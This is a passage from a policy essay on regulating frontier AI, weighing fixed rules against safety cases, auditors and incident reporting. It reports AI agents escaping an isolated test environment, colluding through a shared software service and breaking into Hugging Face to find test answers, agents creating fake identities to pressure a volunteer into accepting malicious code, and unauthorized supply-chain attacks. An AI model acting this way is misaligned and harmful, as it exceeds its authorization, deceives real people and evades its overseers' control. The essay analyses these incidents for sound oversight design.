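- It knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. An older model may therefore serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, much as untested devices from before 1976 became predicates for new ones. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but this is a weaker requirement than having evidence that the model is safe.

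The benchmark condition is harder to meet than it seems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones*, an earlier 32-step AISI network test, in six of ten attempts. The previous checkpoint completed it in three of ten. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, so a developer could describe the two versions as similar. But the newer one also solved an industrial control test that no earlier model had passed. By a standard calculation, a developer would need around 1,000 runs of each version to show that a success rate of about 30 percent had not risen by more than 5 percentage points.

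Ability scores also reveal little about whether a model will stay within its instructions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* recounts that OpenAI described Astra as good at respecting task boundaries. In simulations, however, AISI found that Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorization more often than OpenAI's previous models did. An assessor would need to test for that behavior separately.

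A shared family name isn't enough to justify applying one model's assessment to another either. One model involved in separate misconduct on OpenAI's own systems in July belonged to the same family as Astra. OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model because it had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. That distinction is fair, but it applies equally when a developer wants to reuse a favorable assessment.

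A developer has a good case that two versions of a model are similar when it makes a small, well-understood change, keeps the same uses and safeguards, and tests both versions thoroughly. Updating Alder's filter to block one newly discovered phrasing could qualify, but retraining Alder to work for days without supervision should not, even if its biology scores stayed the same.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy test

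Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, tests a familiar ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Progress was faster than experts expected. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had already revised its forecasts once. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

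Gradual progress can produce a sudden change in pass-or-fail test results. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, a model with an 80 percent chance at each step, independently of the others, completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent it completes about 3 percent of attempts, and at 98 percent about half. In real attacks, a model can often retry a step or find a way around it, but its repeated failure at a long task is still weak evidence that its successor will fail.

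A certificate could have correctly stated that Sol did not break into Zero Energy, but it would have given no warning about Astra. Measuring partial progress is more informative than recording a pass or fail. When Mythos Preview first completed *The Last Ones* in April, AISI reported that it finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps, which a simple fail would have hidden.

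Risk management did better with Astra because the hazard was already on OpenAI's list. The abilities covered by the company's "Critical" threshold include carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it had expanded testing of its safeguards and could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The warning gave others reason to prepare, but it didn't settle how much residual risk was acceptable.

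The change was also less uniform than the Zero Energy result suggests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its tests with real software and hardware rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, so an assessor who looked only at those would have seen no change.

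British authorities learned about the Zero Energy result directly, because AISI ran the test. AISI published the result on December 1, after OpenAI had released Astra.

### OpenAI models break into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident was novel in a more unusual way. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July, agents running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

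OpenAI had planned for an individual agent to test its controls, which were meant to stop agents from making unauthorized connections to the outside world. But it hadn't planned for a group of agents to share what they had learned. Many agents cooperated by turning a shared service for installing software into a message board, and they used flaws in that service that OpenAI hadn't known about.

OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances it had to revisit its assumptions:

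| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents gained unauthorized internet access, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents misusing the shared service | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had compromised the service | OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed testing on July 7 |
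| July 8–13 | Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to its models' role in the break-in | It stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The failure to act on them was the most damaging failure of risk management in the episode. Staff had evidence that the environment was less isolated than they believed, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand why the agents' communication mattered.

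A certificate for Sol as sold to customers would probably have given no warning, because it would have covered the public version, while OpenAI's tests removed several safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The research model, which did most of the damage, would have had no certificate under a scheme covering only released products, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

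Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The EU's enforcement powers over models began only 12 days after that post.

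According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators later spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the models' conduct. This was a useful check, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A regulator with a right to see evidence while an incident is still developing would be a much stronger check.

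### Claude Mythos 5 targets real people in a UK test

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in an AISI test began attacking real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action on the live internet in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

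AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and to make the test resemble a real attack. It had not anticipated that they would use this access to deceive people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but said "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". A risk file could have been complete when AISI first made that judgment but wrong by July.

The conduct is hard to assign to a single kind of novelty. Models could already write persuasive messages, but AISI had not previously seen an agent use social engineering against real people without being specifically instructed to. Mistakes in some prompts also contributed by making it seem that the agent had to leave the intended task to succeed, but similar behavior occurred in runs without those mistakes.

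A certificate of Mythos 5's ordinary behavior would have been hard to apply, because AISI had switched off cyber safeguards that come with the public version. The test shows that an agent can behave this way, but the rate of nine in 43 does not estimate how often customers would see this behavior under different conditions. AISI is also still unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

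The authorities learned much faster than in the Hugging Face case. AISI is itself part of the British government, and its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, but the conduct had begun as early as July 25, and monitoring designed for the test could have stopped it sooner.

### What the remedies cost

A reassessment trigger makes a developer reopen its assessment after a specified event. If OpenAI had treated any unauthorized internet access as a reason to stop and reassess, the trigger would have applied on May 26, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. After the incident, OpenAI imposed stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). Slower research would be much harder to accept if a trigger stopped work every week over harmless mistakes.

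Triggers based on updates also require a lot of staff time. If Alder's developer updates it 40 times a year and a full assessment takes ten people six weeks, reassessing every update would require about 50 people working full time. If a one-week check by one person could identify the five updates that need a full assessment, the work would take about seven people. But the person doing the check would have to recognize the important changes, which developers find difficult when an ability is new.

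Safety margins and expiry dates work best for abilities whose growth developers can measure. If Alder's safeguards can handle a threefold increase in an ability that doubles every eight months, the margin lasts about 13 months. If the ability doubles every 4.7 months, the margin lasts just over seven. The assessment should expire before the margin runs out, with some allowance for faster growth. A tenfold margin would last nearly 16 months at the faster rate, but a developer that insisted on one might delay many models that would have been safe.

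These calculations wrongly assume that ability translates directly into danger. They also can't protect against a hazard missing from the list. An expiry date can give false confidence too. If OpenAI had assessed its test environment in January and set the assessment to expire after a year, the assessment would still have been in force during the July break-in.

Staged release can expose problems that nobody predicted. Suppose a new failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If a developer first releases the model to 1,000 customers who each use it 100 times, the developer has about a 63 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, if someone recognizes it. Releasing the same model immediately to 100 million people who each use it as often would produce about 100,000 failures.

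Staged release delays access for everyone else, including people who could benefit from the model, and gives an advantage to the customers the developer chooses. Trusted early customers are also unlikely to behave like attackers. Staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release of the main model involved. Developers would have to apply the same gradual approach inside the company. OpenAI now does something similar with its restricted research models, which it allows back into use one workload at a time.

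Incident reports can help other developers find hazards missing from their own lists, but only if they include near misses such as the unauthorized access in May, when nobody outside OpenAI had yet reported harm. A broad reporting duty would produce many trivial reports, expose companies to lawsuits and risk revealing security flaws before anyone had fixed them. A regulator could accept confidential early reports and publish the details later, but it would need enough staff to read the reports.

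Searching old records is another way to learn from an incident, and AI makes it easier. Anthropic searched its past transcripts after four incidents in which a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet, although the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a model reviewing the conduct of its own model family might overlook the same things its developers do.

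Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators who will report incidents and verify its safety practices, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators could notice a near miss that employees had dismissed. But a report prevents a repeat only if someone responsible for a similar system acts on it. AISI's agents began their attacks four days after OpenAI publicly explained how its own models had escaped a test, and AISI had not yet restricted its agents' internet access.

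## Can the two be combined, and who would check?

A government can combine the two approaches. It can order developers to encrypt their models' weights and also make them argue, model by model, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then has to decide which requirements to set in advance, who should write them, and who will check that developers have met them.

### How specific should a requirement be?

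*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for making these decisions one requirement at a time. It places each requirement on a scale from broad principles, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement to test every model for dangerous abilities with a named protocol. A principle normally leaves the developer to manage its own risks, while a rule gives a certifier something to check.

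Their first set of questions limits how specific a requirement should be. Do people understand how the risk leads to harm? Do they know what behavior would reduce it? How much does legal certainty matter? Do the companies' interests match the public's? A regulator who can't answer the first two should normally set a principle rather than a specific rule, because a rule aimed at the wrong behavior costs money and may not protect anyone.

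The question about interests gives less guidance. Companies that gain from cutting corners can interpret a principle loosely, but they can also game a rule. Volkswagen, for instance, passed emissions tests with software that recognized when a car was being tested. Schuett and colleagues conclude that poorly aligned incentives call for close oversight, whether the requirement is a rule or a principle.

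Their second set of questions is about whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. The answer depends on which of them has the expertise, can revise the requirement quickly, has interests that match the public's, and can be overruled. A standards body full of industry employees may have the most expertise and still be the wrong choice if nobody can overrule it.

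In 2024, Schuett and colleagues applied the method to nine safety practices and judged that most requirements should stay fairly abstract. The table updates their assessment of three of these practices. The last column is a judgment based on later evidence, not their view.

| Practice | Judgment in 2024 | Reasonable judgment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Keep the requirement abstract and oversee the policies that companies write | Fix the list of risks and the procedure for changing a threshold, but not most of the thresholds |
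| Reporting information to governments | Make it quite specific | Add deadlines and near misses |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Keep it abstract, or set objectives for how well models resist attack | Fix which safeguards must be running, and leave their strength to a safety case |

For the first practice, most thresholds would be guesses, because experts still disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities. But regulators can specify which risks developers must consider, as the EU's Code of Practice already does by naming four for every signatory. Companies have loosened their own policies since 2024. A rule could bar developers from raising a threshold within 90 days of a model reaching it, without setting the threshold.

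Schuett and colleagues were right that governments could write specific reporting rules, since the EU and California now set deadlines in days. The main gap in these rules is the reporting of near misses. Governments could easily write a duty to report any unauthorized internet connection by an AI agent, now that such a connection has preceded a serious break-in.

They expected the best techniques for preventing misuse to keep changing, which is still a good reason not to prescribe a filter's design. But an inspector can easily confirm that a filter is running, so a rule can require a running filter and the developer can use a safety case to show how strong it is.

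### The case for leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI, in which companies would manage their own risks and outsiders would audit them. They compare this to a leash, which allows movement but needs someone to hold it. The guardrails that politicians often call for, they say, suit a road whose route is already known. AI models differ in design, do many jobs and change often, so a regulator can't mark out the safe route in advance.

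One of their examples is a ban on using race as an input to a model. The model could still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, and a blunt ban might stop the developer from finding and fixing the problem.

Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. Perhaps so, but the company already had a backup driver in the car to take over if the software failed, and the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. A management plan that listed the driver as a safeguard could have looked complete.

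Coglianese and Crum accept that fixed rules suit well-specified hazards. A rule could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. An AI braking system can be put through the same test as any other. Coglianese and Crum would add such rules to a general duty to manage risk, which would still have to cover everything the rules leave out.

Coglianese and Crum's evidence that management-based rules reduce harm is weaker than their argument for such rules. They cite the studies of toxic emissions and juice, but neither dealt with rare catastrophes or people trying to defeat the safeguards. They themselves warn that, without continuing oversight, companies may produce the required plans and do little else.

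### The case for binding standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to set standards that developers cannot write alone. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

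A common standard would also weaken the main excuse for abandoning safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because competitors might keep developing AI while it paused. If the law held them all to the same standard, that concern would apply only to competitors outside the law's reach. Requiring each company to manage its own risk doesn't solve this problem, because each can still use what the others are doing as an excuse.

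Specific standards are also easier to enforce. If the law contained Alder's 40-hour rule, a regulator could prove a violation with one number. Under a law that requires only an "adequate" filter, the two sides' experts will disagree and a court will have to choose between them.

Published standards also restrain governments. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI describes as de facto licensing. When officials act without a published standard, developers can't know in advance what will satisfy them, and the public can't tell whether they treat companies alike.

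The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of each argument. A fixed rule to stop after any unauthorized internet access would have interrupted OpenAI's tests well before the break-in. But few rule-writers would have thought to prohibit agents from using a software installation service as a message board, and noticing that agents were doing this required people who were looking for problems they hadn't predicted.

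The two positions are closer than they sound, because a requirement can be binding without being specific. ARI asks for "adequate safeguards", a principle that leaves someone in government to decide what is adequate. Coglianese and Crum would make risk management compulsory and have outsiders audit it. The two sides differ most clearly on who decides how much risk is acceptable. ARI gives the government the final say, while Coglianese and Crum treat a regulator's approval of the company's plan as an option for tools that have caused trouble before. For catastrophic risks, ARI has the better case, since most of the possible victims are not the company's customers.

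### Minimums, hardening and expiry dates

The simplest way to combine the two is to require both a short list of fixed minimums and a safety case. Alder's developer would have to encrypt the weights, run a filter on every answer and report incidents on time, regardless of its safety case. It would then have to show that all its safeguards together keep the risk acceptable. The minimums prevent a persuasive writer from arguing away an obvious precaution, and the safety case covers hazards that the list omits. The danger is that everyone will come to treat the minimums as sufficient. A reviewer can resist this by asking what each safeguard achieves for this model and giving it no credit just for being there.

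A regulator can also start with risk management and turn parts of it into rules as evidence accumulates. Schuett and colleagues recommend this order for most requirements. Suppose ten developers all rely on account monitoring, and a regulator plants suspicious accounts with each of them. The developers that verify their customers' identities catch 90 percent, while the others catch 50 percent. The regulator could then require identity checks for anyone who wants help with advanced biology. To make this comparison, it needs the companies to share a few common measurements from the start. California's law could supply some of the evidence, and Singer and colleagues point out that the state still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be.

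Rules can also loosen with experience. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards a more flexible system from the 1990s. The old rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident, and many people considered them too burdensome.

Safety engineers' deeper objection to hardening is that turning a safety case into a standard defeats its purpose. Writing a safety case is useful because the people who built a system have to work out how it could fail. Once a regulator publishes a template, developers can insert their own figures without doing that analysis, and reviewers can check only that no section is missing. The template's argument may also depend on facts about the first system that aren't true of the next.

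This objection is strong against standardizing the argument but weaker against standardizing a safeguard that many arguments rely on. A rule can require identity checks and still leave the developer to show that they are enough for Alder. Some of the problem remains, because staff will find any fixed requirement easier to work on than the question of what they have overlooked.

Expiry dates address a different weakness by requiring someone to revisit rules that look settled. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year. A pass mark based on this year's models could be badly out of date a year later.

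The default after a rule expires matters more than the expiry date. If the rule simply lapses, developers have a reason to delay its replacement, but if it stays in force unchanged, the expiry date achieves little. A better default would keep the old rule as a minimum and require developers to justify the remaining risk in a safety case until the regulator issues a new rule. An agency would have to run this process, since few legislatures could revise a technical test every year.

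### What checking demands

An inspector with a test can check compliance with a fixed rule, but to check a safety case, a regulator needs an expert who can find flaws in the argument and has the authority to reject it.

| | Fixed rule | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Inspectors trained to run the test | Specialists in each hazard, whom the developers also want to hire |
| Access | The version on sale, plus the settings and logs that the rule names | Also unreleased models, versions without safeguards, internal results and employees |
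| An auditor's easiest way to be lenient | Skip a step, which another auditor can discover | Accept weak reasoning, which is hard to prove afterwards |
| Use in a lawsuit | Shows whether the developer complied | Shows what the developer knew and predicted |

Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a company's practices is much easier than specifying them. This is true when the company's argument for its practices is bad, because a reviewer can reject it after finding one serious flaw. Accepting an argument is harder, because the reviewer also has to consider what the developer may have missed. A regulator that doesn't know enough to specify the practices may not know enough to notice what is missing.

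Reviewers also need much better access than most now get. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that auditors who can only prompt a model can count how often it gives harmful answers to their own questions, but not how often real users ask such questions. They also can't tell which safeguards produced the behavior, and may not know whether the company has since changed the model. These gaps matter less for a certificate that covers a fixed test of one version, but they would undermine most safety cases.

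The regulator must also know what exists and what the developer has tested. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, list the conditions that make drug approval workable: the regulator can identify the product, researchers know many of the likely harms (such as liver damage) and how to measure them, and outsiders can see that trials are taking place. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly because developers keep changing their models, nobody has a complete list of the harms, and a company can run a test privately as many times as it likes.

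Pharmaceutical companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge their next drug. The same incentive should carry over to AI developers, who replace their products even faster.

Hadfield proposes a register to make frontier models visible to governments. Before deploying an advanced model, a developer would confidentially disclose its size, its training data, the tests it had undergone and any known dangers. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a model's registration would quickly cut off its sales. The register would let officials compare the leading models, but it would not set a safety standard. Because it would cover only models that developers want to deploy, it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

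### Paying the auditor and suing the developer

Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor would lose a contract worth $5 million a year by being strict, and leniency has a 5 percent chance each year of leading to a visible failure. The penalty for such a failure must exceed $100 million to outweigh the contract. If the failure is a catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the penalty must exceed $5 billion, which few auditors could pay.

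Penalties after a disaster therefore can't do much to keep auditors honest about rare catastrophes. A regulator could instead test auditors with planted faults, as researchers did with the payment-card scanners. If this catches half of the lenient auditors each year, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough to deter leniency. The method is easiest to use with fixed tests, though a regulator could also submit a deliberately flawed safety case.

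Lawsuits put pressure on the developer itself, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes limiting them as a reward for certification. A certified developer would be immune from injury and damage claims over customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that judges and juries lack the expertise to set standards for such a general technology, and that only about half of the compensation awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims.

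ARI, by contrast, holds that compliance with federal rules should give no immunity. This position is safer while certificates prove so little. If a certifier used a weak test on Alder and an attacker then used Alder to hurt people, Ball's main proposal would stop the victims from suing the developer for ordinary negligence. Ball also suggests a version in which the immunity ends above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million. That would preserve lawsuits over the worst harms, but a developer may be unable to pay for damage on that scale.

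### Four proposals for who checks

ARI wants the government to do the first checks because no mature market of independent auditors exists. Approved private firms could take over gradually, while the government kept the power to step in. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Government examiners wouldn't depend on the developer's fees, and they could use classified information about likely attackers. But companies can pay much higher salaries than the government can, examiners may grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, and their political superiors may want a particular answer.

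*Licensed private auditors.* Under Ball's proposal, a public commission would license several competing bodies, each of which would publish its own standards and audit its clients every year. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive legal protection. If a body was negligent, the commission could revoke its license, and all its clients would lose that protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax auditor. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one body certified three of the largest developers, revoking its license would remove legal protection from all three at once. The market is also small, so an auditor with only two frontier clients could lose half its income by failing one of them.

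Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a version in which the government still decides how much risk is acceptable. Officials would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would turn that outcome into technical requirements, and each developer would have to choose a regulator. The government would then judge the regulators by results. It could do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents, but for biological weapons it would have very few incidents to count.

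In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by the US brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would submit their models to the new body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), the White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

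Industry money could attract good staff, but credit-rating agencies, which also took fees from the companies they rated, lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that industry fund shared testing equipment and neutral sources fund the work of deciding what counts as safe. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, so a body with 30 days would also have to rely on faster tests or start with an unfinished model.

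*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) focuses on how deeply auditors investigate, regardless of who employs them. It proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would help customers distinguish a brief review from months of close access. As with the levels in the Common Criteria, a higher level would indicate a more thorough examination, but not necessarily a safer product.

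For now, the most sensible division of work is for private laboratories to run the fixed tests, with planted faults to check that they report honestly, and for government examiners to judge the safety cases. A court or a second laboratory can correct a bad test result fairly easily, but a lenient judgment about a catastrophic risk may go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens.

### Dividing the requirements for Alder

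Three hazards from Alder's development call for different mixtures.

| Requirement | Fixed by rule | Argued in the safety case | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights (mostly a rule) | Encryption, access lists and a cap on outgoing data | Which thieves these measures would stop | Private assessors, with help from security agencies |
| Test for dangerous abilities (both) | Who tests, which version, the minimum effort and disclosure of every attempt | Whether the tests brought out Alder's full abilities, and what the results mean | Private laboratories for the fixed tests, government specialists for the argument |
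| Prevent loss of control (mostly a safety case) | Stopping and reporting after specified warning signs | Why Alder would not escape its developer's control, or could not | Government examiners inside the company |

Theft of the weights is the easiest of these hazards to define. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues put security controls in the middle of their scale, because the details vary and some attacks on AI systems are poorly understood. But they noted that experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance, and that national security agencies know a lot about sophisticated thieves.

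A cap on outgoing data is an example of a good rule. If Alder has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights fill 2 terabytes, and servers limited to sending 20 gigabytes a day would need at least 100 days to leak the whole file. An inspector can check that limit. The developer must then explain how it would stop a thief who compresses the file or an employee who walks out with a disk.

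Schuett and colleagues advised against detailed rules for capability testing, even in voluntary standards. The best ways to bring out a model's abilities vary by model, and the developer's staff usually know them best. That is still a good reason to leave the methods open, but a rule can fix the testing conditions. It could require that testers get a version without safeguards, spend a minimum amount of time and computing power on it, and hand over every result, including those from abandoned attempts. A standard set of tasks, replaced each year, would let the regulator compare Alder with other models. The developer would still have to argue that a low score reflects low ability rather than poor testing or a model holding back.

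For loss of control, nobody can yet give good answers to the first two questions in Schuett and colleagues' method. Experts disagree about how it might happen, and no test can establish that a model will stay under control, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested. A fixed pass mark would therefore give false comfort. Regulators can still write rules about warning signs, such as an agent connecting to the internet without permission, disabling a monitor or trying to copy its own weights. The developer would have to stop the run, report the incident and get an examiner's agreement before restarting. The examiner needs to be inside the company because the most dangerous model may never go on sale.

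The law should also specify what happens when the examiner can't tell whether the safety case is sound. Rejecting every doubtful case could hold back a harmless model for months, but accepting them all would make the review pointless. If Alder runs only on its developer's servers and people can shut it down quickly, a limited release might be a reasonable compromise. For a model that could run most of its developer's research by itself, rejection is the better default, because the developer might no longer be able to correct a mistake.
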